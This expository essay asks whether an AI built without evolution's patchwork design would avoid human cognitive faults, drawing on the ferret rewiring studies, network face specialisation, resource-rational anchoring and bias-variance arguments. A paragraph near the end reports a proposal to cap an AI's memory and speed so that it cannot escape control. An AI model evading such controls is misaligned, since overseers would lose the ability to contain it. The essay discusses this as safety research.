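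The most direct challenge to Tooby and Cosmides is the idea that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out with much the same structure everywhere and learns most of what it does. Its supporters trace it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) extends this into a theory of the whole mind. It proposes that people are born with a general method of learning, a system of rewards, a rough layout of brain regions and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn everything else of importance. Cannell compares the brain to a computer and the mind to software that the computer writes for itself.

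Cannell also suggests that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to switch connections between cortical regions on and off. A person doing something new could then combine learned skills from several regions, as a program calls different functions.

This would change the explanation of many human errors. Cannell writes that most cognitive biases would "dissolve, or become learning biases". On his view, people make a given error because they have not had the time, energy or motivation to learn a better method. Someone who misjudges probabilities, for example, may never have learned to calculate them. But people still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after they are told about it, so learning the truth does not remove at least some errors. Cannell could reply that knowing a fact is different from retraining the visual system.

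His best evidence comes from rewired ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex, and removed one of the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex through its existing connections.

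In a normal ferret's visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons with the same preferred angle form clusters. The clusters are arranged around points called pinwheel centres, like slices of a cake, each with its own preferred angle. When the rewired ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them stripes at different angles and recorded activity in the auditory cortex. All four animals they imaged had clusters and pinwheels there, and individual neurons were as selective about angles as those in a normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

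The local wiring had changed as well. Connections from a single point in the visual cortex typically reached about 12 separate patches of cells. They also reached about 12 in the rewired auditory cortex, but only 4 in a normal one.

But the rewired cortex only partly resembled normal visual cortex. It had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with the normal 4.5, and its clusters were larger and less regular. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, had already found that rewiring changed the links between the two hemispheres but left those from the thalamus to the cortex unchanged.

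The ferrets could also see with this part of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of each animal's brain. The researchers trained the ferrets to go one way when they showed a light to the normal side and the other way when they played a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for light, although the signal had arrived in the auditory cortex. Mind Hacks concludes that the animals experienced it as light, but the behaviour shows more directly that they classified it with other lights. Their vision through the rewired pathway was less sharp than normal.

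Cannell suggests crude surgery as one reason for the poorer vision and the less orderly map. Sharma and colleagues note that most fibres reaching the rewired cortex came from a different type of eye cell from those that supply the normal visual cortex, so the input may have been worse. They also think the differences point to limits on how far experience can reshape the cortex. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

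The experiment also tested only a narrow case. The surgeons operated before the connections from the thalamus had entered the main part of the cortex, so the results do not show that an adult brain could change as much. Sight and hearing are also similar, since both send the cortex orderly signals from a sense organ. A region that can switch from one to the other might still be unable to learn to plan or to understand grammar.

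Evidence from people whose brains have not been surgically rewired supports the same conclusion. Cannell cites brain scans of blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. They process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision, which is hard to explain if those regions contain fixed programs for seeing.

### What a general learner has to explain

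The main objection to Cannell is that brain regions serve the same functions in almost everyone. When surgeons stimulate the same place in the brains of different epilepsy patients, the patients feel sensations in the same part of the body. Damage to Broca's area typically makes speech difficult, and damage to Wernicke's area affects the understanding of language. A commenter on Cannell's essay argues that this consistency, which extends to other species, is what we would expect if the brain had evolved modules.

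Cannell answers that damage to a computer also destroys whatever software was running on the damaged part, so losing an ability after an injury does not show that the ability was innate. This accounts for the injuries but does not explain why each ability is found in a consistent location. A better answer is that nerves from the eye normally arrive at the same place in every brain, so the region there learns to see. The ferret experiments support this, since moving the input also moved the visual function. But this answer assumes that the long-range wiring is innate, and wiring can strongly influence what a region learns.

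Another difficulty is that many mammals can do complicated things soon after birth, before they have had time to learn them. Cannell replies that the balance between learned and innate behaviour depends on lifespan and brain size, so humans, with long lives and large brains, would rely more on learning. The commenter agrees that humans rely more on learning, but points out that all mammals share the same basic brain plan, so the difference is one of degree.

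The amount of data a learner needs is also evidence of how much is built in. Salatiello points out that image-recognition networks have typically needed thousands of examples of each category, while people can often learn a new category from one. People must therefore start with stronger inductive biases, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some generalisations over others, or carry over more from earlier learning. Cannell takes deep learning's success as evidence that a general learner needs only a little built-in knowledge. But when a network has seen far more data than a person has, its success doesn't show that people manage with equally little built-in knowledge.

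On present evidence, Cannell is probably right that much of the detailed content of the sensory cortex comes from experience. The case for innate structure is stronger for the routes that carry signals around the brain and for the systems that make some things rewarding or frightening. Cannell accepts that infants are born with simple tastes and fears, which experience later refines. The philosopher David Buller, a critic of Tooby and Cosmides, also allows that evolution might create innate motives without innate knowledge.

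Some human shortcomings may be learned and others built in. A person might learn to anchor on the first number they hear but be born with the rewards that make procrastination tempting. Even if the cortex is a general learner, an AI without those rewards could avoid procrastination, which humans cannot easily escape.

### A large box of tools

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a view of the brain between a collection of special-purpose programs and a single general learner. He suggests on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that human brains are flexible because they contain an unusually large set of mental tools that can be combined in many ways. Each tool may be well made, but no overall plan unites them.

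He takes the idea from single-celled organisms, many of which produce far more enzymes than they need at once. The surplus takes a lot of resources to make, but it lets them adapt to new conditions by combining enzymes differently. Hanson illustrates this with a toy problem in which evolution has to wire simple logic gates to turn four inputs into four outputs. Four gates can produce every possible result, but they can be wired in so few ways that evolution easily gets stuck. With sixteen gates, many different circuits do the same thing, so evolution can change the wiring step by step without losing what already works.

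This qualifies the report's earlier point about path dependence, because spare parts can allow changes that a leaner design doesn't. Hanson contrasts brains with skeletons, which change shape more slowly because they have no spare bones to put to a new use.

He points out that people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and that patients can often recover functions after brain damage, sometimes even after losing half of the brain. Both observations fit a large set of tools that can be combined in different ways, but they would also fit Cannell's general learner, which could teach a healthy region to do a damaged one's job. The two accounts differ over whether the tools existed before learning began, and neither observation settles that.

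Hanson's account would also allow neural reuse, in which one brain region contributes to many different tasks. A fault in a widely used tool could then cause errors in tasks that seem unrelated. A programmer trying to remove one error might have to change a tool that many useful abilities depend on.

Hanson applies his account to whole brain emulations, which he calls ems. He thinks the brain has so much spare capacity that operators could remove 50% to 90% of an em's modules and it could still do a particular job. He gives no experimental evidence for that range. If he is right, an operator could remove some faults along with the parts the job doesn't need, but the em would probably become less general.

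### Could intelligence have a compact theory?

Sotala left open whether general intelligence rests on a simple principle or a collection of tricks. Hanson expects AI developers to progress mostly by collecting more and better tools if no grand theory turns up. Wolff (2016) proposes such a theory in *The SP Theory of Intelligence*. He argues that one operation, compressing information by lining up patterns and merging the parts that match, can account for language, reasoning, planning and learning. His computer model takes up less than 500 kilobytes, and he suggests that the idea could be as important for intelligence as the double helix is for biology. However, many of the advantages he lists are only potential, and the program's small size does not show that it could reach human-level intelligence.

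The size of the genome provides a more general argument for a compact theory. Human DNA contains about three billion base pairs. Each can take four forms and so carries two bits, giving about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Recording the destination of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would fill about 460,000 gigabytes, some 600,000 times as much as the whole genome. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection individually, so it must encode rules for growing them, and experience must supply much of the rest.

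The genome's size of 750 megabytes limits how much detail can be innate, but it doesn't rule out innate modules. A short rule can produce a large structure, and a few thousand rules could lay out many specialised regions. The genome is also large compared with a theory, at about 1,500 times the size of Wolff's program, and it relies on living cells to carry out its instructions. The argument better supports the idea that learning could start from a modest amount of built-in structure.

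A simple learning method can produce a complicated mind. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, yet Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in language models trained with it. Cannell expects the brain to be similar, with simple learning machinery and a vast amount of learned content. A programmer who discovered the brain's learning method and implemented it cleanly would still not have written the learned content, where errors could arise.

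### Specialisation that nobody designed

Researchers can use trained networks to test whether specialisation needs an evolutionary history. People recognise faces partly with regions of the visual system that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. *A tale of two lexica* describes three explanations that Katharina Dobs and her colleagues considered for why the brain processes faces and objects separately. The separation might be an accident of evolution, a result of when the brain handles each kind of image, or a good way to do both tasks.

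*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) tested the last explanation by training networks with the same architecture on different tasks. Networks trained to categorise objects did badly at recognising individual faces, and vice versa. When a network learned both tasks, it split into largely separate systems for faces and objects. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." According to the MIT News article, *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing stayed general and the later ones specialised, much as in the brain.

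The researchers supplied some of the division themselves, because they chose the two tasks and gave the network labelled examples of each. They also did not show that the network's face system was closed to other information, as Fodor's modules are. But their result weakens the inference that a specialised region is innate. Specialisation can even appear without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* discusses evidence that networks with random weights can perform some simple visual functions. A newborn's response to faces might therefore come partly from the general structure of the visual system, without any program that evolved for faces.

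How the brain handles faces is still unsettled. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, a central debate is whether the monkey brain's main area for recognising objects uses special mechanisms for faces or the same mechanisms for everything.

Language models now provide a very different case. In the brain, according to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace from which other processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer would affect the state at the last layer, from which it produces words:

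J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

The list of numbers h represents the model's state. The researchers averaged the effect over a thousand texts, and over both the next word and later ones, so J shows which words a state generally makes the model more likely to use. The directions associated with these words make up what they call the J-space.

The researchers selected these internal states only because the model could put them into words, but the states also had other features of a workspace. They carried meaningful content from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still classify the mood of a text or extract an answer from a passage, but its accuracy on questions that needed two steps of silent reasoning fell to near zero under the strongest suppression. Its performance on mathematics problems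 dropped much less if it could write out its steps, much as people find long sums easier on paper.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested for the sudden commitment that accompanies entry to the workspace in the brain. They gave the model sentences containing an artificial blend of two country names. In the early layers, the model's internal state varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From roughly the layer where the workspace began, it settled sharply on one country or the other.

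The workspace is also small. It typically holds about 25 active word directions at once, and it never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity beyond what random directions could explain. The count is not directly comparable with the four or five chunks of human working memory, because several directions may represent one idea and the model can look back at its text. But neither a designer nor evolution set the workspace's size, so a human-like limit can apparently arise from training.

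The resemblance has limits. Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence that the rest of the model consists of closed modules, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating as it does in the brain. The researchers were also studying their own company's models. In an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache report that Anthropic's team did some further work in response to their questions. It is also unclear why the structure appears. A shared workspace may be useful for any system that reasons in steps, or the models may have picked up some of its features from text written by people who have one.

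### Which faults would an AI share?

The argument for a clean slate works if a fault belongs to an innate module. Some evolutionary psychologists think jealousy comes from a dedicated module that evolved in response to infidelity. If they are right, a programmer can leave out the module and the AI will not have that source of jealousy, though it might still learn to imitate jealous people.

Faults that people learn are harder to avoid, because leaving out the brain's innate parts doesn't remove them. Face pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in objects such as electrical sockets, is an example. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) trained five networks with the same architecture on different combinations of face and object tasks. None of the networks was trained on illusory faces. The study then compared them with brain recordings from 22 people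 who had looked at real faces, illusory faces and similar objects without a face.

Networks trained to categorise objects matched the brain recordings better than those that were not, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14 against 0.07 to 0.08. These correlations are weak. Gupta and Dobs had expected that training networks to identify individual faces would raise them, but it did not. However, only the network trained on both tasks relied on face-like features, such as "eyes", when it classified illusory faces as faces, much as people do when they make the same mistake.

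The other-race effect, in which people are worse at telling apart faces of a race they see less often, also appears in networks trained to identify faces. Gupta and Dobs report that networks trained only on general object recognition do not show it. A network can therefore develop the effect without inheriting a faulty module from humans. Changing the training would be a more promising remedy than redesigning the architecture.

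Some faults might instead come from the learning method itself. Suppose the brain learns by giving too much weight to whatever was rewarded most recently. That one rule could cause many different human errors, and an AI that copied it would be prone to them even if its experience were unlike a person's. An AI with another learning method might avoid those errors and have different faults. Salatiello notes that artificial networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem that is typically less severe in people.

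Researchers can separate innate, learned and method-based causes of error more easily in a machine than in a person. They can keep the architecture and learning method fixed and change the training, as Gupta and Dobs did, or keep the training fixed and change the method. They cannot rerun a child's development with a different learning rule, so for most human errors they can only infer the role of each cause.

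## Which human shortcomings come from patchwork design?

Gary Marcus takes human errors as signs that the mind is a kluge. Jason Collins, in *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, accepts that evolution is path dependent and that nobody would design some of our mental structures from scratch. But he thinks Marcus rarely shows that a particular error comes from that history. The cause of an error matters to an AI programmer because a fault that comes from bad construction is easier to leave out than one that any thinking system has a reason to keep.

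### Four explanations for a flaw

Collins says an apparent flaw in the mind could be a kluge, an adaptation, a trade-off or a mismatch. An adaptation looks like a flaw but solves a problem that people faced repeatedly. In a trade-off, improving one feature would make another worse. A mismatch is a strategy that used to work but backfires in a modern environment, as a craving for sugar does when sweet food is easy to get.

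These explanations lead to different predictions, including about AI.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Would an AI share the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Kluge | A better design would cost nothing extra, and a lineage with a different history has it | Only if its makers copy the faulty part |
| Adaptation | The error leans towards the mistake that cost our ancestors less | Only if its mistakes have similar costs |
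| Trade-off | Reducing the error makes something else worse | Yes, to the extent that it faces the same trade-off |
| Mismatch | The error fades when the task resembles ancestral conditions | Not the human version, but it may have its own |

The same flaw can have several explanations. The craving for sugar was an adaptation when ripe fruit was scarce, and it became a mismatch once sugar was cheap.

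A kluge is the hardest explanation to establish. Biologists can compare vertebrate eyes with octopus eyes, but nobody can make a similar comparison for deliberate reasoning, because no separate lineage has evolved it to a human level. Psychologists therefore have to argue largely by ruling out other explanations. An AI could eventually provide the missing comparison. If it did the same work with similar resources but without the fault, the fault was probably avoidable. Finding the fault in an AI would prove less, because the AI might have learned it from text that people wrote.

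Collins thinks Marcus seldom works through alternative explanations. Marcus ends most chapters of *Kluge* by blaming the way evolution added a recent deliberative system to an older, reflexive one, with little evidence of how the older structures cause the behaviour. On mental illness, he doubts that schizophrenia spread because visions helped tribal shamans, but he leaves aside most other evolutionary explanations. His chapter on choice collects well-known inconsistencies. For example, people switch their preference between two public health programmes when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. Collins agrees that some of these decisions are flawed, but points out that Marcus does not ask whether they come from a strategy that works well with sparse and noisy information, or from one that suited an earlier environment.

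*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) sorts human biases in a similar way, into shortcuts that save computation, errors that lean towards the less harmful mistake, and artefacts of laboratory tasks that evolution never prepared people for. These correspond roughly to trade-offs, adaptations and mismatches. None of the categories covers kluges, so someone using this kind of classification can miss them as easily as Marcus can find too many.

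### Is there a flaw to explain?

Some of the errors may not exist. Collins points out that many experiments in *Kluge* have since failed to replicate, including those that found that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly, that holding a pen between the teeth makes a cartoon funnier, and that thinking about professors improves trivia scores. He would also doubt the other studies from that period, though he thinks Marcus could find enough experiments today to support his case.

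Whether an answer is an error also depends on who sets the standard. Ying and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine tests for AI systems, on subjects such as irony, morality and social support. People agreed with the single official answer to each question 69.7% of the time on average. On whether a remark was supportive, the figure was only 45%, lower than if they had guessed. An answer key is probably wrong if most people disagree with it about what sounds supportive.

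Marcus's standard is often a computer. He compares human memory with what he calls postal-code memory, in which a computer gives every item an address and goes straight to it. Collins asks how much storage a perfect memory would need, what that storage would cost and how long a search would take. An address also helps only someone who already knows where to look. A person trying to remember an actor's name may have the plot of a film and a vague image of a face. Computers can search by content too, but to do it quickly they need an index, which takes up space and needs updating. A fair comparison would be with a memory that answers the same kinds of question on the brain's energy supply. (Forgetting may even help people learn, which would make it a trade-off.)

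### Misread signals and misjudged odds

Men tend to overestimate how sexually interested women are in them. Marcus considers this a kluge, while Collins describes it as a possible adaptation. If missing a real opportunity reduced a man's expected number of offspring nine times as much as making an unwelcome advance, he would do best to make an advance whenever the chance of interest was above 10%. Most advances made at chances just above 10% would fail, but evolution would still favour men who made many unwelcome advances to avoid missing a few real opportunities.

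If this explanation is right, the bias should reverse when the opposite mistake is more harmful. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list a corresponding bias in women, who tend to underestimate men's commitment. For a woman in the ancestral past, trusting an uncommitted partner would often have been the more harmful mistake. It is hard to explain biases in opposite directions as simply the result of bad construction.

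But the difference in harm between the two mistakes justifies the man's action, not his belief. He could correctly judge the chance to be 10% and still act. An engineer would keep the estimate accurate, so that it could serve other purposes, and change only the threshold for acting. If evolution distorted the belief instead, Marcus may be partly right, because the direction of the error would be an adaptation but the brain's way of producing it would be a kluge. An AI would not have this particular bias unless its training punished the same mistakes unequally, though unequal penalties might well make a medical screening system lean towards false alarms.

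Some errors about probability may come from a mismatch between how a problem is presented and how people reason well. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is may think a positive result means a 90% chance of having it. The problem is easier with whole numbers. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. So do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the roughly 98 positive results, or about 9%, are therefore correct.

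Trazzi and Yampolskiy report that people do better at statistical prediction when they receive information as frequencies. One explanation is that our ancestors met events one at a time and never saw a percentage. But frequencies also require less arithmetic, so the improvement could come from saving effort. The error would then be a trade-off between accuracy and effort. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to compare frequencies with percentages in problems that require equally little arithmetic.

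A program that applies the rules of probability would get the same answer in either format. For a trained system, the training data plays a role similar to that of an ancestral environment. A driving system trained only on dry roads might brake too late on ice because the conditions differ from those it learned in.

### Making the best of limited resources

The trade-off explanation has the most developed theory behind it. The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the fact that thinking takes time and attention that a person could use for something else. A mind is resource-rational if it makes the best use of what it has. For a single decision, it should use the procedure h that gives the largest value of

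E[benefit of the result] − E[cost of computing it]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and h can be any procedure that the brain is able to run. A shopper who spends ten minutes comparing cartons of milk may find the cheapest one, but would usually have done better to take the first carton that cost a reasonable amount.

A person doesn't have to work out this formula before each decision, which would itself take a lot of computation. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most situations. These procedures may be imperfect, because the processes that found them also had limited information.

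Some apparently irrational behaviour then makes sense. Suppose that one of two levers pays out on each turn, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. Always choosing the left lever wins 70% of the time, but people often choose each lever about as often as it pays, which wins only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues in which a person decides by imagining outcomes. Someone who imagines a single outcome and acts on it will choose the left lever 70% of the time. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining, relying on one imagined outcome earns the most reward per unit of time, because the person can move on sooner. The theory also predicts that people should think more when more is at stake, and other studies found that larger payments moved people towards always choosing the better lever.

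Resource rationality is compatible with a badly built brain. Lieder and Griffiths take as given which operations the brain can perform and how long each one takes. A patchwork history may well be part of why the brain has those operations. People could therefore be making excellent use of poor equipment. Even if human procedures were perfect for human brains, a programmer whose AI had different basic operations would have no reason to copy them.

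### Why it can pay to stop too early

Anchoring is the best-studied example. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman's *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* starts from the premise that neither minds nor machines can calculate exact probabilities except in the simplest cases, so both have to approximate. It proposes that people begin with an initial guess and repeatedly consider small changes to it. They always accept a change that makes the estimate more plausible and sometimes accept one that makes it less plausible. After enough changes, the initial guess no longer affects the estimate, but each change takes time, and people stop before that influence is gone.

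A simplified case with exact numbers shows why stopping early can be rational. Suppose that the anchor is 100, the right answer is 40, and each step leaves 80% of the remaining error. The estimate falls from 100 to 88, then to 78.4, and so on. After n steps the error is

60 × 0.8ⁿ

The first step removes 12 units of error, and each later step removes 80% as much as the one before. Suppose a step is worth the effort only if it removes more than one unit of error. The twelfth step removes 1.03 units and the thirteenth would remove only 0.82, so it is best to stop after 12 steps. The remaining error is about 4.1, which leaves the estimate on the anchor's side of the right answer.

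| Cost of a step | Steps worth taking | Final estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 88 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 | 44.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 40.4 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 40.05 | 0.05 |

If each step of thinking took less effort, the bias would shrink but not disappear. Each step would remove a fifth of the remaining error, so another step would be worthwhile only while that fifth outweighed the effort of taking it. A machine that needed a thousandth of a person's effort per step would therefore have roughly a thousandth of the bias, which few users would notice.

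In this case the thinker knows how much each step will help, which a real person does not. Lieder and colleagues therefore assume that people take a fixed number of steps that works well on average. Someone who always takes 12 steps still has about 7% of the distance between the anchor and the answer left to cover, so an anchor of 1,000 would leave their estimate about 66 units too high. A more absurd anchor should cause a larger error, and the researchers could test this prediction.

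The calculation also assumes that the AI works by adjusting a starting guess. A program that can look up the answer, or calculate it directly, has nothing to anchor on. An AI that must approximate might use a method with no starting guess and make different errors. (Language models can anchor too, though not necessarily to save effort.)

### Predicting buses

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the theory by varying the penalties for time and error separately. They asked people online to predict when a commuter would get on a bus, given the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten earlier departures. Each participant made predictions under four conditions. In one they lost 30 points for every second they took, in another they lost 10 points for every unit of error, in a third they faced both penalties,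 and in the fourth they faced neither.

In one experiment, 24 participants (after exclusions) came up with their own starting guess. In another, the researchers gave 43 participants an anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. They then measured how far predictions moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

| Condition | Adjustment from own anchor | Adjustment from supplied anchor |
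|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the theory predicts, people adjusted most when they were penalized only for errors and least when they were penalized only for time. The supplied anchors also shifted predictions, which averaged a delay of about 12 minutes after a high anchor and 10 after a low one. The bias grew in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the true delay.

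These results support a trade-off but do not rule out a kluge, because a badly designed mechanism can also work harder when errors matter. The researchers used only two levels of each cost, so they could not tell whether people gradually adjust their effort or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking. Switching would fit Marcus's picture of a deliberative system attached to an older, reflexive one.

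Critics can also point out that even when there was no penalty for taking time and a high penalty for errors, people moved only 57.8% of the way from their own anchors to the correct answer, and 44.4% of the way from supplied ones. In the worked case, someone with no penalty per step would keep adjusting until the error disappeared.

This gap is limited evidence of bias, for two reasons. First, even when time was free within the experiment, participants could have spent it on other paid tasks, and a perfect prediction was worth only one cent in the experiment without supplied anchors and less than three cents in the other. Second, bus delays are partly random, so nobody could have adjusted by 100%. A perfect forecaster who sees only the timetable and the arrival time will predict something near the average delay, which is too high for buses that turn out to be early and too low for very late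 ones. Some of the apparent anchoring would therefore remain even without an anchor. The two-minute effect of the supplied anchors is better evidence of bias, since only the anchoring question differed.

### Can a suitable cost excuse any error?

A theory that fits every possible error doesn't explain why people make the ones they do. In the worked case, a person who stops after three steps estimates about 71. Stopping there is the best possible choice if each step carries a penalty equal to 7 units of error, even though the estimate looks like a serious mistake. An observer who sees only the estimate can always find a penalty that makes it rational.

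The method that Lieder and Griffiths recommend seems prone to this problem. A researcher assumes certain limits, works out the best procedure under them and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. With enough revisions, almost any behaviour could come out as optimal.

Researchers can defend against the charge of choosing costs to fit known behaviour by setting the costs in advance, as the bus experiments did, or by predicting behaviour that nobody has observed. Lieder and colleagues made such a prediction with an algorithm that searches for the best procedure under given costs. They applied it to a game in which people choose between bets and click to reveal what each would pay. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the algorithm produced an unfamiliar shortcut: look only at what each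 bet pays for the most likely outcome, and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this shortcut in the kind of game for which it is best.

The theory also fails sometimes. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather evidence for longer than would earn them the most reward for their time, although saving effort should make them stop early. In the bus experiments, people adjusted their guesses by about a fifth or a quarter even when taking time lost them points and accuracy earned them nothing. Perhaps they enjoyed being right, but adding that enjoyment to the formula after seeing the results would be the kind of excuse critics object to.

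Belief polarization is a more serious difficulty. Some people who receive evidence against a belief that is central to their identity come to hold it more strongly. A person short of time might reasonably ignore the evidence, but saving effort does not explain why the belief would become stronger. Loyalty to a group might explain it, and the error would then be an adaptation.

Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present their theory mainly as a way of building models. In planning research they review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, though they followed the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. The missing 14% is a sensible place to look for kluges, because the benchmark already allows for limited resources. The gap doesn't prove that kluges exist, since the model may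 have left out a real constraint or people may not have had enough practice.

### Simple rules when data are scarce

Anchoring shrinks when computation is plentiful. Other biases can be useful when data is scarce, however much computation is available. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) takes this argument partly from work published in 2009 by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton. On this view, the main advantage of simple rules is that they can be more accurate, and saving effort is a by-product.

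The reason is that a prediction can go wrong in two ways. A rule has bias if it is off in the same direction on average. It has variance if its predictions change a lot depending on which examples it happened to learn from. Leaving aside noise that nobody can predict,

average squared error = bias² + variance

A flexible method has little bias but may fit accidents in a small sample as if they were a pattern. A rigid rule reduces this variance but adds bias.

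Suppose someone moves house and wants to estimate the average length of the new commute. Individual journeys typically vary by 10 minutes either way (a standard deviation of 10). A simple rule is to assume that the new commute takes as long as the old one. If that is wrong by 4 minutes, the rule's squared error is always 16. Averaging the first four journeys has no bias, but its variance is 100 ÷ 4 = 25, which a faster computer would not reduce, so the simple rule is better. After seven journeys the average is better, because its variance has fallen to about 14, and after 25 journeys its variance is 4.

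An AI with only four journeys to learn from has the same problem as a person, so it too needs some bias. But if it knows roughly how far commutes tend to differ, it can combine the two rules, giving the old commute 61% of the weight and the four journeys 39%. The squared error then falls to about 9.8, which is lower than with either rule alone. A person who ignores the new journeys is still more accurate than one who relies only on them.

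Fabi and Hagendorff go further and recommend building human cognitive biases into AI. They expect this to help where conditions change quickly and old data can mislead, but not in systems that have almost unlimited computing power, sort things into fixed categories and face little change between training and use. They support this with forecasting research in which simple methods matched or beat complex ones, for instance in predicting infectious disease. They call their proposal tentative, and the forecasting studies predate today's AI systems.

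Their argument also has a gap, because every learner needs inductive biases, but not necessarily human ones. Confirmation bias and anchoring are only two of many ways to prefer some conclusions over others, and a designer can choose a bias that suits the task. Copying a human bias makes most sense when the AI must learn about the same kind of world from as little data as people have, and when nobody knows of a bias that would work better.

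### Limits that machines do not share

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths generalises the point about resources in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He argues that limited time, computation and communication determine the problems that human minds have to solve, and that many familiar features of human intelligence follow from these limits. Machines that face other limits should therefore differ from human minds.

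A human lifetime limits how much data a person can learn from. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on text that would take a person 5,000 years of non-stop talking to say, a comparison Fabi and Hagendorff repeat from Griffiths. The brain's energy supply also restricts computation, and *Less is More* (2025) links this restriction to both the small size of working memory and the slow firing of neurons. People can pass on what they know only by putting it into words or demonstrating it, and the learner has to reconstruct it, whereas an AI company can copy a trained network in full.

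These limits may also produce human strengths. People see few examples and have little time, so they have to learn efficiently and judge which problems deserve their time. *Less is More* treats the brain's restrictions as a design principle that favours simple and economical solutions. On this view, a machine without these limits would avoid some human errors but face less pressure to develop the same abilities. Fabi and Hagendorff add that limits alone are not enough to give a machine those abilities, because evolution had a very long time to find ways of coping with scarcity.

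Machines have limits too. Suppose a decision depends on 100 yes-or-no facts. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Ten more facts would make it take about a thousand times as long. No hardware removes the need for shortcuts in problems like this. Griffiths's argument supports the view that a machine's shortcuts need not be the same as ours, since the best shortcut depends on which resources are scarce.

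Some designers might impose human limits on purpose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend restricting an AI's memory and processing speed, and perhaps giving it some human biases, so that it cannot far exceed human abilities and escape control. The argument for an AI without human failings assumed that programmers would not choose to copy faults, but they might do so for safety. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits would not be enough. A machine that thought no faster than a person could still think much better if it made better use of each step.

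## Can a human limit be removed without losing an ability?

Marcus's advice to copy the mind selectively will fail wherever an ability cannot be separated from a fault, because a designer who copies the ability will also get the fault.

One way to test whether a fault is inseparable from an ability is to look for a system that has the ability without the fault. If one exists, the link comes from how humans implement the ability, and it is necessary only if no such system is possible. Many cases fall in between, because a designer can often remove the fault by accepting another drawback, such as greater use of time or storage.

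### Recall by cue and recall by address

People usually find a memory through a cue, such as a smell or part of a name. Suppose someone remembers three acquaintances. Anna has red hair and plays the cello, Ben has red hair and plays chess, and Carla has black hair and plays the cello. The cue "red hair, cello" matches Anna on two features and the others on one each. A simple model of recall gives each memory a chance in proportion to its match:

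P(recalling i) = match of i ÷ sum of all the matches

Anna comes to mind with a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1), or 50%. The other 50% is split among people who resemble her. This loss of accuracy is called interference, and it happens because similar items share a representation. But the overlap also lets someone who has forgotten the cello narrow the search to Anna and Ben, and someone who meets a new cellist can guess what she might enjoy from what Anna and Carla enjoy.

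In a computer's postal-code memory, address 17 always returns Anna's record, no matter how many other records resemble hers. But typing 71 by mistake may return a record that has nothing in common with hers, and the address doesn't help with the new cellist.

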